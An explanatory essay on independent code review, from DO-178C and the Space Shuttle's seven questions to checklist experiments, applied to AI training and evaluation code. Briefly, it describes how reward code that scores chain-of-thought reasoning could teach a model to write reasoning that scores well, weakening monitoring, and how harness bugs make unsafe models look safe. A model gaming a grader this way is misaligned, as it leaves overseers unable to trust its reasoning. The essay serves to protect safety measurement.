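# Independent code review with a checklist of past mistakes, from avionics to AI training and evaluation code

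## What independent review is, and what it would check in AI code

Independent code review is the examination of a program by someone who did not write it. Aircraft certification, the approval needed to carry passengers, requires it for the most critical software. Reviewers often work from a checklist, and some organisations base each question on a past mistake, adding a new question when a new kind of error occurs. The checklist for the Space Shuttle's flight software had seven questions.

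Companies that build AI models test whether a model will help with a dangerous request or deceive the people it works for. They use the results to judge whether the model is dangerous or misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend). These safety measurements come from ordinary software, and a mistake in that software can make a dangerous model look harmless. Could engineers protect the measurements by reviewing this software the way they review aircraft software?

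### What the airliner standard requires

The main standard for airliner software is DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA finished in 2011. Regulators accept it as one route to approval, and others exist in principle. In its guidance, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European regulator EASA expects applicants who use DO-178C to satisfy every objective for their software's level.

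The level depends on the worst effect the software could have, which a separate safety assessment works out. Level A is for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure, one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Level B covers hazardous failures, level C major ones and level D minor ones. (There is also a level E, for software with no effect on safety. It has no objectives at all.)

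Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*, a handbook from a company that sells testing tools, counts 71 objectives in DO-178C, 43 of them about verification. Verification means checking what each stage of the work has produced, through reviews, analyses and tests. An analysis gives repeatable evidence, as when a tool proves some property of the code. A review relies on judgement, and the standard describes it loosely. It may be an inspection guided by "a checklist or similar aid", so even in aviation the checklist is only a suggestion. AdaCore's *A Fresh Take on DO-178C Software Reviews* (2024), by two certification engineers at a maker of programming tools, quotes the checklist line and adds that the standard prescribes no particular method of review.

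Independence is a stricter requirement. Someone other than the developer must verify the item, or a tool must do so to an equivalent standard. AdaCore counts 31 objectives for reviews and analyses, of which 16 require independence at level A, 7 at level B, and none at levels C and D.

*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reconstructs the argument behind the standard and lists the objectives that need independence at level B. Seven of these are review objectives. Three concern the high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. Someone other than their author has to confirm that they comply with the requirements for the whole system, that they are accurate and consistent, and that their algorithms are accurate. Another three require the same checks on the low-level requirements, which are detailed enough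 to program from. Only one concerns the source code, and it requires a check that the code complies with the low-level requirements. Level A keeps all seven and adds more than seven others.

This emphasis follows from the purpose of independence, which is to stop a single misinterpretation from affecting both the design and its verification, according to LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a tool vendor's summary of the official commentary on the standard. A programmer who has misread a requirement will write the wrong code and then a test that the wrong code passes. So someone other than the programmer who wrote the source code should write the tests for the low-level requirements.

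### An inspection, step by step

The most formal kind of review is the inspection, a meeting where participants have assigned roles, read the material beforehand and record defects. Michael Fagan of IBM described it in 1976. IBM's *Inspections in Application Development*, a manual first issued in 1977, and NASA's *Software Formal Inspections Standard* (1993) describe the procedure in enough detail to follow one piece of code through it.

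When a programmer finishes a module of, say, 300 lines, a specially trained moderator checks that it is ready, picks the inspectors and sends them the code and the design it should implement. If the inspectors do not know the design, the programmer gives them an overview. Each inspector then reads the material alone. At IBM, inspectors did this with a checklist and a table of the errors that earlier inspections had found most often. One such table covered 348 errors, of which 26 percent were logic errors and 22 percent were design errors.

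At the meeting, one inspector acts as reader and takes the group through the code by paraphrasing it. The reader is never the author because, according to IBM, the author's own interpretation could unintentionally hide an error. (In a walk-through, the looser kind of review that inspections were meant to improve on, the author usually does lead the group.) A recorder writes down every defect. Nobody proposes solutions, since the only aim is to find errors, and the meeting stops after two hours even if the group hasn't finished.

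Each defect gets a type, such as logic, data or interface, and a severity. A defect is major if it would cause a malfunction or prevent a required result, and minor otherwise. The author then corrects the code, a stage both documents call rework. In the follow-up, the moderator checks that the corrections are complete and, under NASA's standard, that they introduced no new defects. If the author changed a lot, the group inspects the module again. IBM suggests five percent of the material as a possible threshold.

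IBM collected the errors found in inspections in a database and used it to write checklists for later inspections, an early form of the growing list of past mistakes. This works only if people report errors honestly. IBM warned managers that inspectors would play down errors if the counts were used in appraisals, since the inspectors' own work would be inspected next. NASA ruled out using the data to evaluate personnel.

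For systems programming, IBM planned for reviewers to cover about 125 lines an hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting. Other kinds of code went much faster. At the systems programming rates, a 3,000-line program would take four people roughly 150 person-hours in total. One IBM project with three designers and thirteen programmers had 38 percent fewer errors than a comparable component that had gone through walk-throughs, and it saved programming time overall. However, this is a single project, measured by the company that promoted the method, and the comparison is with a weaker kind of review rather than with no review.

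### How far the reviewer stands from the author

People use "independent" for at least three different arrangements. The aviation standard requires only that the reviewer be someone other than the author. LDRA states explicitly that the reviewer can work for the same company and within the same reporting structure as the author.

A further step is to use a reviewer from another team. IBM wanted the moderator to come from outside the team that had produced the work, but the inspectors could be the designers and testers of the same program. An outsider is less likely to share the team's assumptions, though he may not know the code well enough to see what is wrong with it.

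Review can also come from an outside organisation. In aviation this is the certification authority, which typically holds four reviews over the life of a project, covering the plans, the development, the verification and the final evidence. It checks whether the developer has met the objectives and does not reread every line. In the United States the review is not entirely external, because much of the oversight falls to engineers whom the FAA approves but the companies employ, as Rushby (2011) describes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. He grants that this may look like a conflict of interest. The case for it is that these engineers know their systems better than an external reviewer would, and that there are more of them.

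All three arrangements have counterparts in AI. A colleague may approve a change to the code, a separate team within the company may check an evaluation, or a government institute may run its own evaluation. Below, "independent review" means only that the reviewer did not write the code. Where the reviewer needs to be more independent than that, this should be stated explicitly.

### One episode through the training code

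Training code is the software that feeds data to a model, measures how well the model did and updates its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts at a task, called episodes, and the update makes successful attempts more likely.

The code takes a task from a dataset, say a math problem whose answer is one half, puts it in a fixed format, and passes it to the model, which writes several attempts. Each attempt usually starts with a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Errors can already occur at this stage. The stored answer may be wrong, the format may differ from the one used when the model is deployed, or a length limit may cut the attempt off before the answer.

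Next comes the reward code, the part of the training code that scores each attempt. It picks out the answer and hands it to a grader, a program or another model that assigns the score. In a simple version of the method, the code then subtracts the average score of the group from each attempt's score:

$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, and $A_i$ is the attempt's advantage. The update raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others.

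Suppose that of four attempts, one answers "0.5", one answers "1/2" and two are wrong. The rewards should be 1, 1, 0 and 0, which gives both correct attempts an advantage of +0.5. But if the grader compares text and accepts only "0.5", the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is then 0.25, the attempt that answered "1/2" has an advantage of −0.25, and the update makes a correct answer less likely. The program still runs without an error, and over many problems the average reward will probably still rise, because the model can learn to write decimals.

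In the last step the code computes a loss, the quantity that training reduces. For this method it is

$L = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i \sum_t m_{i,t}\,\log p(y_{i,t})$

where $G$ is the number of attempts, $p(y_{i,t})$ is the probability the model gave to the $t$-th piece of text in attempt $i$, and $m_{i,t}$ is a mask, equal to 1 for text that the model wrote and 0 for text that came from elsewhere, such as the output of a tool. If the mask is off by one position, or covers the wrong stretch of text, the formula still yields a number and training goes on. Finally the program changes the weights and copies them to the machines that generate the next attempts. If the copy fails, those machines go on using an old version of the model.

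Errors of this sort damage the model directly and safety measurements only indirectly. The connection is closest when a measurement relies on the model's chain of thought. Developers read this text, or have another model read it, to find out what the model is doing or intends, and monitorability is how well a reader can do this. If the reward code scores the reasoning along with the answer, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which would make the text weaker evidence of what the model is doing or intends.

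### One test task through the evaluation harness

An evaluation harness is the software that gives a model its test tasks, runs the model, scores the results and aggregates the scores. It isn't shipped to customers, but there is a precedent for reviewing it as strictly as a product. NASA required software for testing or accepting a product to go through the same inspections as the product.

In a task that tests whether a model could break into a computer, the harness first sets up a sandbox, a sealed-off machine on which the model can do no harm. It writes the instructions and sends them to the model, then runs the model's commands and returns the output until the model finishes or reaches a limit. The full record of the run is called the transcript. A grader reads all of the transcript, or only the end, and assigns a score. Another piece of code then turns several hundred scores into a percentage.

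Something can go wrong at each of these points. The sandbox may lack a program that the task needs, so the model fails and the harness wrongly records a lack of ability. The limit may be too short. The grader may read only the final message and miss a break-in that happened ten steps earlier. The code that aggregates the results may count a repeated run twice or divide by the wrong total.

Many of these errors push the result the same way. When a flight control program produces no output, somebody finds out soon. A model that produces no output in a safety test has done nothing dangerous, and the test may well count that in its favour. (The opposite happens too. A grader that searches for alarming words can mark a refusal as harmful because the refusal repeats the request.)

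An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A harness sends a model 200 harmful requests and scores each answer with this function:

```
def score(answer):
    if contains_harmful_content(answer):
        return "harmful"
    return "safe"
```

The server is busy, and 40 requests time out. The harness stores an empty answer for each one. An empty answer contains no harmful content, so the function returns "safe". Of the 160 real answers, 48 are harmful. Suppose also that the 40 missing answers timed out because they were long, and that the model complies in most long answers. If they had finished, 32 of them would have been harmful.

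| Treatment of the 40 empty answers | Harmful | Total | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as safe | 48 | 200 | 24% |
| Left out | 48 | 160 | 30% |
| Run again with more time | 80 | 200 | 40% |

The harness reports 24 percent when the true figure is 40. The obvious fix, leaving out the empty answers, recovers less than half of the difference because the missing answers are not a random sample. If the developer tests a new version on a slower server, more requests will time out, and the new version will look safer than the old one even if the two behave identically.

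This is a silent error, which changes results without a crash or a warning. Testing is poorly suited to finding it because the program finishes and prints a plausible number. Somebody has to read the function and check what it does with an empty string. The example is invented, but published benchmarks have contained similar scoring errors.

### Correct code for a wrong requirement

An inspection might not find the error in that function. NASA defines a defect as something incomplete or incorrect relative to the software's requirements or the programme's standards. Suppose the written requirement is "An answer counts as safe if it contains no harmful content." The function does exactly that, so an inspector who compares the code with the requirement line by line will pass it.

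The aviation standard has the same limit, and its users know it. DO-178C has independent reviewers compare the software requirements with the requirements for the whole system, but those system requirements come from outside the standard. Holloway and Graydon point out that if they are bad, following the guidance may simply lead to their correct implementation. This is tolerable in aviation because there is a separate safety process, in which other people work out what the system has to do to be safe.

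Rushby, writing when DO-178C was new, found that essentially all known failures of flight software came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. That fits the view that review and testing catch errors in code but are much weaker on errors in requirements. The evidence is thin because companies do not publish their internal data, which limits the count to failures serious enough to lead to an incident report, and because aircraft software also goes through an enormous amount of testing. Rushby thought the approach seemed to work rather well, but said nobody knew exactly how well, or why.

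The problem is probably worse for AI code. Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C alone would not serve a community in which software developers create their own requirements. Much evaluation code is written that way. The researcher who writes the scoring function has often also decided what "safe" means, and may never have written the definition down, which leaves a reviewer with no requirement to check the code against.

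A checklist of past mistakes can fill part of that gap. The question "What score does an empty answer get?" does not depend on any requirement, so it gives the reviewer a standard for checking the function even where the author's definition doesn't cover the case or is wrong. But the question will be on the list only if someone has made that mistake before and noticed it.

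## The Space Shuttle: seven questions drawn from past errors

The Shuttle's seven questions originated with a failure in a training simulator in 1981. Most of this account comes from *The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System* (Spector and Gifford, 1984), a long interview with the IBM managers responsible for the flight software.

Four computers flew the Shuttle together during ascent and re-entry. They ran the same program on the same inputs, so if one computer broke down, the others could carry on. But an error in the program would affect all four at once. To protect against that, NASA had a fifth computer with a smaller flight program, which another company, Rockwell, had written separately. The crew could switch to it by pressing a single button.

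By the time of the interview, IBM had about 100 people writing the onboard software and about 80 verifying it. The two groups had different senior managers, and the verifiers worked as if nobody had tested the software yet. For the first flight, about 50 of them spent two years building around 1,000 test cases for guidance, navigation and control.

### The lock-up of September 1981

In the autumn of 1981 the Shuttle lost some of its tiles in a fuel spill, which delayed its second flight by about a month, so the crew returned to Houston for more practice. On 30 September they rehearsed an emergency in which the engines fail and the Shuttle dumps fuel and lands in Spain. Just before the dump, all four primary computers locked up, and a large X appeared across the displays.

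Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, adds that the crew switched to the backup after ten seconds and that the backup worked. But Jack Clemons, who managed the software's development and verification at IBM, thought the Shuttle would probably have had difficulty landing on a real flight. The same error was present on the first flight, in April.

Four or five of IBM's best people needed two days to work out what had happened. The fault was in a fuel-dumping routine that other parts of the software could call at several points in a flight. The routine ran in steps, with the computer doing other work between them, and a counter kept track of which step was due. In the simulation, the routine had started during ascent, and the crew had stopped it partway through. When the software called it again later, nothing reset the counter to the first step.

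Suppose the routine has four steps and stops after the second. On a restart it should run steps 1 to 4, but the counter is still at 3, so it runs steps 3 and 4 and then tries to run a step 5 that doesn't exist. On the Shuttle, the computers jumped to a place in memory unrelated to the fuel dump and ended up in a loop, handling the same interrupt over and over and running nothing else.

Orr, who had tested parts of the software, instead says the routine restarted because the third main engine failed between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second. In both accounts, the routine started a second time without a reset. A half-second window would also help explain why so many test cases missed the error. Simulator time was scarce, too. One of Orr's tests needed 18 hours on the simulator, and he was allowed three hours each weekend, so a single run took six or seven weeks.

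### From error reports to questions

IBM routinely studied its escapes, the errors that had passed a check meant to stop them. Clemons's team noticed that this one resembled three or four earlier errors in other parts of the software, all with milder effects. In each case, a routine that needed more than one pass had misbehaved when it restarted after an interruption. The code that opened the Shuttle's vent doors, for example, used one pass to command the doors to open, the next to check whether they had opened, and a third to check how much time had elapsed.

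IBM had already explicitly asked its people to look for initialization and cleanup problems, meaning values that a program fails to set at the start or clear at the end. The lock-up was such a problem, and they missed it despite the request. A reviewer told to look for initialization problems will probably check that the counter has a starting value, which it did. To find the lock-up, he also has to imagine somebody stopping the routine halfway and something else starting it again.

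The managers gave the reports on these errors to three employees fairly fresh from school and asked them for a systematic way to analyse multi-pass code. After about a week and a half, they had seven questions.

Clemons did not list the questions in the interview. Orr's presentation contains a set for multi-pass code, which in slightly simpler words runs as follows:

1. What starts the activity, and what ends it?

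What does the code do if, while the activity is in progress,

2. data changes that the code assumes to be fixed?
3. a varying value that the code uses in a decision turns out to be something unexpected?
4. the activity restarts before it has finished?
5. something ends the activity early, such as a request for a new one?
6. the activity takes longer to finish than expected?
7. the activity restarts after it has finished, normally or abnormally?

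There are seven questions when counted this way, and they may well be the original ones. But Orr doesn't say so, and he prints them as one question followed by another with six parts. IBM later built these considerations into its regular inspections, so the wording may have changed.

The fourth question describes the lock-up almost exactly. The third would have exposed it too, since a reviewer answering it would have to check what happens when the counter has a value with no matching step. The seven questions apply to any code that works in several passes, not just code that deals with fuel or doors, and a reviewer can answer most of them by tracing what the code would do.

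### The trial and the full search

Before using the questions widely, IBM tested them by asking a random group of analysts and programmers to examine a handful of modules, only some of which had errors of this type. The group found all of these errors and raised several false alarms.

The trial shows that people who had not written the questions could use them. It is much weaker evidence of how many more errors a good reviewer would find with the questions, because no second group examined the same modules without them. Later experiments did compare reviewers with and without checklists. The sample was small, Clemons gave no exact numbers, and the errors in it were of the kind the questions had been written to catch.

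Then the whole organisation went through all of its modules with the seven questions. This produced about 35 potential problems. In many cases IBM had to ask people at other organisations whether the situation could arise at all, since the answer depended on how the Shuttle or the ground equipment behaved. In the end 17 of the problems were real:

$\frac{17}{35} \approx 0.49$

So about half of the flags were correct. Only one of the 17 errors would have had a serious effect. It involved a countdown process that a launch hold could interrupt. The process returned to its correct starting values only if the ground sent a signal when the countdown resumed, and IBM had wrongly assumed that the ground always sent it. Without the signal, the Shuttle would have lost the safety checks on its solid rocket boosters during ascent. IBM patched this one before the second flight.

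The search by the entire organisation found only one serious error, but the code had already been through IBM's ordinary reviews, an enormous amount of testing and a flight into orbit, all of which had missed the error. Setting up the search also took little effort, though that excludes the hours the organisation then spent reading code.

### The error that somebody explained away

After the trial, Clemons was confident that the group had found everything, but the full search missed another multi-pass error. A code review found it in March 1986, while IBM was preparing the software for a new computer. The error was in the code that connected two of the Shuttle's fuel systems. If a second engine failed during the first 1.5 seconds of a certain sequence, a value changed halfway through, and the control jets could fire with no propellant. Switching to the backup computer would not have helped,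 because the jets would still have had no fuel. Orr lists 24 missions that flew with this error.

The second question covers this error. IBM's own analysis, which Orr reproduces, concluded that the 1981 search should have found it. Apparently a reviewer did look at the variable but "explained away" the problem, because the requirements for moving from one kind of emergency to another were confusing. The method led the reviewer to the right place, but the reviewer wrongly judged that the situation could not occur.

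IBM had a similar difficulty with variables that several processes shared. If one process changed such a variable while another was using it, the four computers could fall out of step. There wasn't enough memory or processor time to protect all of them, so programmers wrote thousands of explanations, which they called alibis, of why particular variables needed no protection. A software tool listed the exposed variables for every release, but people had to judge the alibis, and a change in one module could make an old alibi false. Before the Shuttle's fifth flight, the team missed such a problem in a major design change, and the computers failed to synchronise about 13 hours before launch.

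Both cases suggest that when one person dismisses a flag, someone else should check it again. Half of the flags in 1981 were false alarms, so reviewers had probably got used to finding reasons why a problem was not real.

### When the verifiers read the code

The seven questions provide little evidence about independence, because the whole organisation used them, including the people who wrote the code. The separate verification group provides better evidence. At first it tested the software only against the requirements, without looking at the code, because its members believed that enough test cases would find every problem.

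Tests of this kind tend to miss errors in code that goes beyond the requirements, because no requirement leads to a test of that code. So analysts began to read the code as well, and in Clemons's experience this revealed many problems that running test cases could not.

Clemons managed three departments that verified guidance, navigation and control, and later took over a fourth that verified support functions. The first three read the code as part of their work, while the fourth only ran tests. Per person, the first three found many more errors, although some of the gap may have come from the departments checking different software. More than half of their error reports came from reading code, which was also much cheaper than running test cases. Clemons said that if he could start again, he would make independent code inspection mandatory for the whole programme.

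The argument against letting verifiers read the code was that they would lose their objectivity and might misread the requirements in the same way as the programmers. To guard against this, the departments had an analyst study the requirements and write the test plan first, then read the code and add to the plan. An AI developer could do the same by having the reviewer of a scoring function write down what score each kind of answer should get before reading the code.

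Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who works on software safety, lists code reviews as just one of many reasons the Shuttle software was so good. The others include careful planning, detailed requirements, realistic testing, a stable workforce and NASA's firm control over its contractors. Her account, which appears in a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology (2024), also says that claims the software was "bug-free" are untrue.

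### Errors that stayed in the software for years

By the early 1990s IBM had turned its response to the lock-up into a standard procedure. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) lists four steps: remove the fault, identify its root cause, correct the weakness in the process that let it through, and search the rest of the software for similar faults. The seven questions came from the third and fourth steps. The study also states that the 1.4 million lines of support software IBM used to build and test the flight code must meet the same quality standard, since flaws in the support software can mask errors in the flight code.

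Hickey, Klausman and colleagues (2011), in *The Legacy of Space Shuttle Flight Software*, credit the process with one of the lowest defect rates in the industry. But according to Orr, more than 300 errors remained in the flight program when the Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, in an accident unrelated to software. Finding those errors took the next 25 years.

IBM's own measure was more favorable. The company calculated that its checks caught about 80 percent of errors before it built a new version and 98 percent before it released one. But these percentages count only known errors, so they fall slightly each time someone finds an old one.

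After the Challenger accident, the Shuttle didn't fly until September 1988. NASA and its contractors used the gap to carry out many audits, which they called re-validation. In each audit, they took an earlier error and looked for others like it. During this period they found five errors that had been present on earlier flights and could have killed a crew.

| Found | What could go wrong | How it was found |
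|---|---|---|
| March 1986 | Jets fire without propellant | Code review for a later change |
| April 1986 | An invalid entry on a display overwrites system tables | Developers working on a later change |
| July 1986 | Ascent routines run during the final approach | Verification test |
| October 1986 | Computers stop while they are switching control of equipment | Crew simulator |
| April 1988 | A safety task does not start if an engine fails at liftoff | Code audit by another contractor |

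Only the last of these clearly came from an audit. A reader at McDonnell Douglas, who worked for NASA under a subcontract, noticed that the number of engines previously available started at 0 instead of 3. IBM had had standards for initializing variables since before the first flight, so a rule already covered this known type of error. The error still survived for at least seven years, until someone from another company read the code.

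The invalid-entry error got into the software in 1983, two years after the seven questions, and none of them covers it. A programmer had left out a pair of statements that mark where a block of code begins and ends. The design chart showed them, and an inspector comparing the chart with the code should have noticed they were missing. But the block ran to two and a half pages and contained several smaller blocks of the same kind, which made the omission hard to see.

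Code inspection alone can also miss errors. In 1982 IBM released what Orr calls an "ultra simple" change after a code inspection but no testing. The change replaced a fixed limit of 0.05 g with a value that NASA could set for each mission. The requirements used feet and seconds, the software used g, and nobody converted the number, so the limit became 1.61 g. The crew simulator exposed the mistake before the software flew.

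Orr counts 17 errors of the most severe class in released software since 1981. Running the software revealed ten, and static analysis (examining the code without running it) revealed seven. None appeared in flight. After the Shuttle returned to service in 1988, nobody found another potentially fatal error in software that had already flown. The audits probably contributed to this, although new computers in 1991 also allowed much more testing.

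### The outside verifier

NASA also paid outside companies, mainly Intermetrics, to verify the software independently of IBM and Rockwell. For some time, NASA argued that its own checks and the developers' were adequate without this. In 1992 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, convened a committee under Leveson to examine the question. The committee concluded in *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) that NASA should keep the outside verification and make it more independent.

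Intermetrics had found errors in the interface between IBM's primary software and Rockwell's backup. Each developer inspected its own software and accepted the other's description of the interface without checking it. Intermetrics wrote four reports of the most severe class about the interface, including one on a situation that could have shut down all of the Shuttle's main engines.

The committee found IBM's processes good in general, and noted that reviewers now explicitly checked for types of error that earlier reviews had overlooked. But it also found that inspectors paid little attention to abnormal situations, such as a crew mistake or a hardware failure. They considered these explicitly only in questions about how loops end and about multi-pass activity. The multi-pass questions were still in use twelve years after the lock-up. The committee cites an earlier study by Herbert Hecht,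 which found that rare conditions were the leading cause of the errors discovered late in testing. Handling them better during design and early tests could have avoided more than half of the failures.

A weakness of a checklist of past mistakes is that reviewers may look less hard for anything it doesn't cover. Clemons had seen this danger by 1984. Most of the few errors that still escaped came from unlikely combinations of events, and he had set up a new team to do for those what the graduates had done for multi-pass code. But the reports of these errors had nothing else in common, which must have made it much harder to turn them into questions.

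The committee's other example is a failure in orbit in 1992. The Shuttle Endeavour was approaching an Intelsat communications satellite when a rendezvous calculation failed to settle on an answer. The code mixed single- and double-precision numbers, storing some with fewer digits than others. IBM could say that it had written the code correctly, because the requirements had specified the precision of those numbers. Its inspectors compared the code with the requirements and generally did not check whether the requirements were right.

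Another company, Rockwell, had a rule that might have helped. Its coding standard required programmers to write a justification before storing a double-precision result in a single-precision variable. IBM's inspection procedure did not prohibit the practices that caused the failure. Some contractors regarded their procedures as proprietary, and NASA had no common guidelines. The committee recommended that NASA write some and require its contractors to share their experience.

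Intermetrics had also come close to finding this error in advance. After an earlier report about precision, the NASA board that controlled the software asked for a search for similar cases. Intermetrics built a tool that found more than 3,400 places in IBM's code where the precision was mixed, and began to sort them by whether digits were lost. To save money, the programme then limited the detailed analysis to safety-critical functions. The rendezvous calculation wasn't classed as one, so nobody examined it. The committee thought Intermetrics might well have found the error if it had been allowed to continue.

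Intermetrics was a separate company and its staff had not written the flight code, but the board that ran the software programme set its budget and decided what it could investigate. The committee recommended that an organisation separate from the Shuttle programme be responsible for the outside verification. An earlier committee had recommended the same, but NASA had not done it for software.

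## Experiments on checklists in code review

IBM's trial of the seven questions had no comparison group, but later experiments on checklists did. Researchers gave reviewers material with known errors, gave only some of them a checklist, and counted the errors each group found. In most of these experiments, the checklist made little measurable difference. A simple reminder to look for a certain kind of error sometimes had a very large effect.

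### A reminder, with and without a checklist

In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 developers, most of them working software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java online. The code let users register for a web service, and the researchers had deliberately included two security flaws. When a database query failed, the program wrote the whole query to a log file, including the user's unencrypted password. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old method of scrambling data that attackers know how to break.

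One group of developers got no special instructions, and a second got a request to look for security flaws. The third and fourth groups got the same request plus a checklist. One of these groups got a general list of 22 questions, and the other got a list of seven that all applied to this code. The questions came from OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance, and both lists had items that pointed to the two flaws. Developers had to answer each item with yes, no or irrelevant, and the website warned them if they left any blank.

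| What the reviewers received | Developers | Found the password in the log | Found the weak scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Request to look for security flaws | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Request and 22 general questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Request and 7 tailored questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues report that the developers who received the request, with or without a checklist, were eight times more likely to find a flaw. That figure is an odds ratio, which makes the effect sound larger than it is. Across both flaws, reviewers without instructions found 12 percent and those with only the request found 54 percent, so a few lines of text raised detection a little more than fourfold.

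Adding a checklist to the request had no significant effect. The tailored list did slightly better on the weak scrambling flaw, but the groups were too small to tell whether this was luck. A 95 percent interval calculated from the published estimates runs from 0.4 to 4 times the odds of finding it without the list. The checklist probably didn't add as much as the request had, but it could have been useful or slightly harmful.

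Afterwards the researchers showed everyone the flaws and asked those who had missed them why. Many said they lacked the knowledge. One developer with a checklist had considered MD5 and decided it was a good choice. A question about scrambling methods can lead such a reviewer to the right line, but he will still answer it wrongly, much like the Shuttle reviewer who explained away the error in the fuel system. Of the 76 developers with a checklist, 32 thought it had helped. A few had ignored it or read it only after finishing the review.

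### General questions and detailed procedures

Older experiments had also found little benefit from checklists. In 1995 Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili published one with 48 graduate students in computer science, who worked in teams of three. In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta describe repeating it with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company. The participants inspected requirements documents rather than code. One document, of 31 pages, described a car's cruise control and had 26 known faults. The other, of 24 pages, described a monitor for the water level in a steam generator and had 42 known faults. The researchers had not planted any of these faults.

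Some teams worked in whatever way they liked, others used a checklist compiled from several industrial ones, and the rest used what the researchers called scenarios. Each scenario was a procedure, based on part of the checklist, for finding one class of fault, such as inconsistent data types. Each member of a team followed a different scenario.

Among both students and professionals, teams with the checklist found no more faults than ad hoc teams, while teams with scenarios found more than either. The meetings added nothing overall, because for every fault first noticed at a meeting, the team lost about one that a member had found alone and never reported.

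But every reviewer, including those on the ad hoc teams, had received a classification of fault types, such as missing functionality and inconsistent information. The checklist only added detailed questions to it. So this experiment, like the comparison between the request and the checklists in the Java experiment, tested what a checklist adds for people who already know what kinds of error to look for.

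Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) repeated the study independently in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* and got partly different results. But like the original study, theirs found no significant difference between checklist and ad hoc reviewers, according to Braz and colleagues.

A larger set of data comes from industry. In 2008 the software researcher Les Hatton applied formal statistical tests to 308 inspections that industrial engineers had carried out over three years. He found no evidence that checklists significantly improved them. The differences between individuals were much larger, with some engineers finding faults ten times as fast as others. On average, one engineer found about 53 percent of the faults. If two such engineers worked separately, and each was no more likely to miss a fault because the other had missed it, together they would find

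$1 - 0.47^2 \approx 0.78$

or 78 percent. The real figure would probably be lower, because a fault that is hard for one person tends to be hard for another. Even so, a second reviewer may well add more than a checklist does.

Engineers without a checklist may still have a method. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) is an observational study of reviewers whom colleagues had recommended as especially good. They followed their own strategies and adapted them to the code as they went. If many of Hatton's engineers did the same, a list of general questions would have added little.

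### Reviewers who found almost nothing

A checklist might help inexperienced reviewers more, since they have no such strategies. Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues hired 70 Java developers from an outsourcing company in India for *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (2022) and analysed the results of 67. Most of them did not regularly review code, and 39 had already worked more than eight hours that day. They reviewed three changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor that few of them knew. The changes contained 3, 9 and 10 errors, some original and some added for the experiment.

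One group had no guidance. Another had a checklist of 18 questions adapted from Microsoft's, with at least one question relevant to each error. A third group had the same questions in a guided form. The software highlighted one class or method at a time, showed the questions that applied to it, and let the reviewer continue only after marking each one as checked.

| Average share of errors found | No guidance (29 people) | Checklist (23) | Guided checklist (15) |
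|---|---|---|---|
| Small change, 3 errors | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Large change A, 9 errors | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Large change B, 10 errors | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |

On each change, at least half of the reviewers in every group found no errors. The checklist seemed to help on change B, the most complex of the three, but it only raised the average from about 0.1 errors found per reviewer to 0.4. The guided version seemed to help on the small change, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers allowed for differences in stress, working hours, review time and mental effort. Reviewers who used the guided version also took about half an hour longer to complete the three reviews.

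Some of these results may be due to chance. Three changes, two kinds of checklist and two measures (errors found, and errors found per unit of time) make twelve comparisons, and the researchers counted results as significant at thresholds of up to 10 percent. At 10 percent, about one of the twelve would look significant even if checklists had no effect.

The main problem was probably that the reviewers did not understand the code. On three questions about how change B worked, they got an average of 1.4 right. The checklist lowered the mental effort they reported for that review from 5.3 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale. But on the small change, reviewers who reported more effort found more errors, so it isn't clear that a review should feel easy.

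*A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the field, concludes that checklists help in complex reviews and may do harm in simpler ones. The jEdit figures weakly support the first claim. They don't support the second, because the reviewers with the plain checklist also did better on the small change.

### Whether known errors blind reviewers to others

A checklist could also do harm if reviewers concentrate on the listed errors and overlook the rest. Clemons had seen this danger at IBM, and one reason to expect it is availability bias, people's tendency to rely on whatever comes to mind most easily. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites an eye-tracking and brain-imaging study in which developers often fell back on familiar patterns or recent experience when judging unfamiliar code.

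The Java and jEdit experiments can't show whether a checklist makes reviewers miss errors that aren't on it, because their checklists covered every error that the researchers counted. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested this more directly in *Primers or Reminders?*, though with a single review comment in place of a checklist. They gave each of 85 developers one of two short Java programs with three seeded errors, two of the same type and one of a different type. About half of the developers saw an earlier reviewer's comment that pointed out one of the two matching errors. The researchers wanted to see whether these developers would find the other matching error and whether they would miss the error of the different type.

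In the first program, the comment was about a missing value. The program crashed if another part of the software passed it "null", Java's marker for no value. Reviewers rarely check for this because they assume the other part of the software already has. Of the 21 developers who saw the comment, 13 (62 percent) found the second error of this type, compared with 2 of the 17 (12 percent) who saw no comment. This is encouraging for evaluation code, where an empty answer from the model is a similar kind of missing value.

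In the second program, the comment was about a corner case, an unusual input for which the program returned a wrong result. Reviewers look for such errors anyway. Of the 22 developers who saw the comment, 10 found the twin error, compared with 8 of the 25 who did not see it. The difference is not significant.

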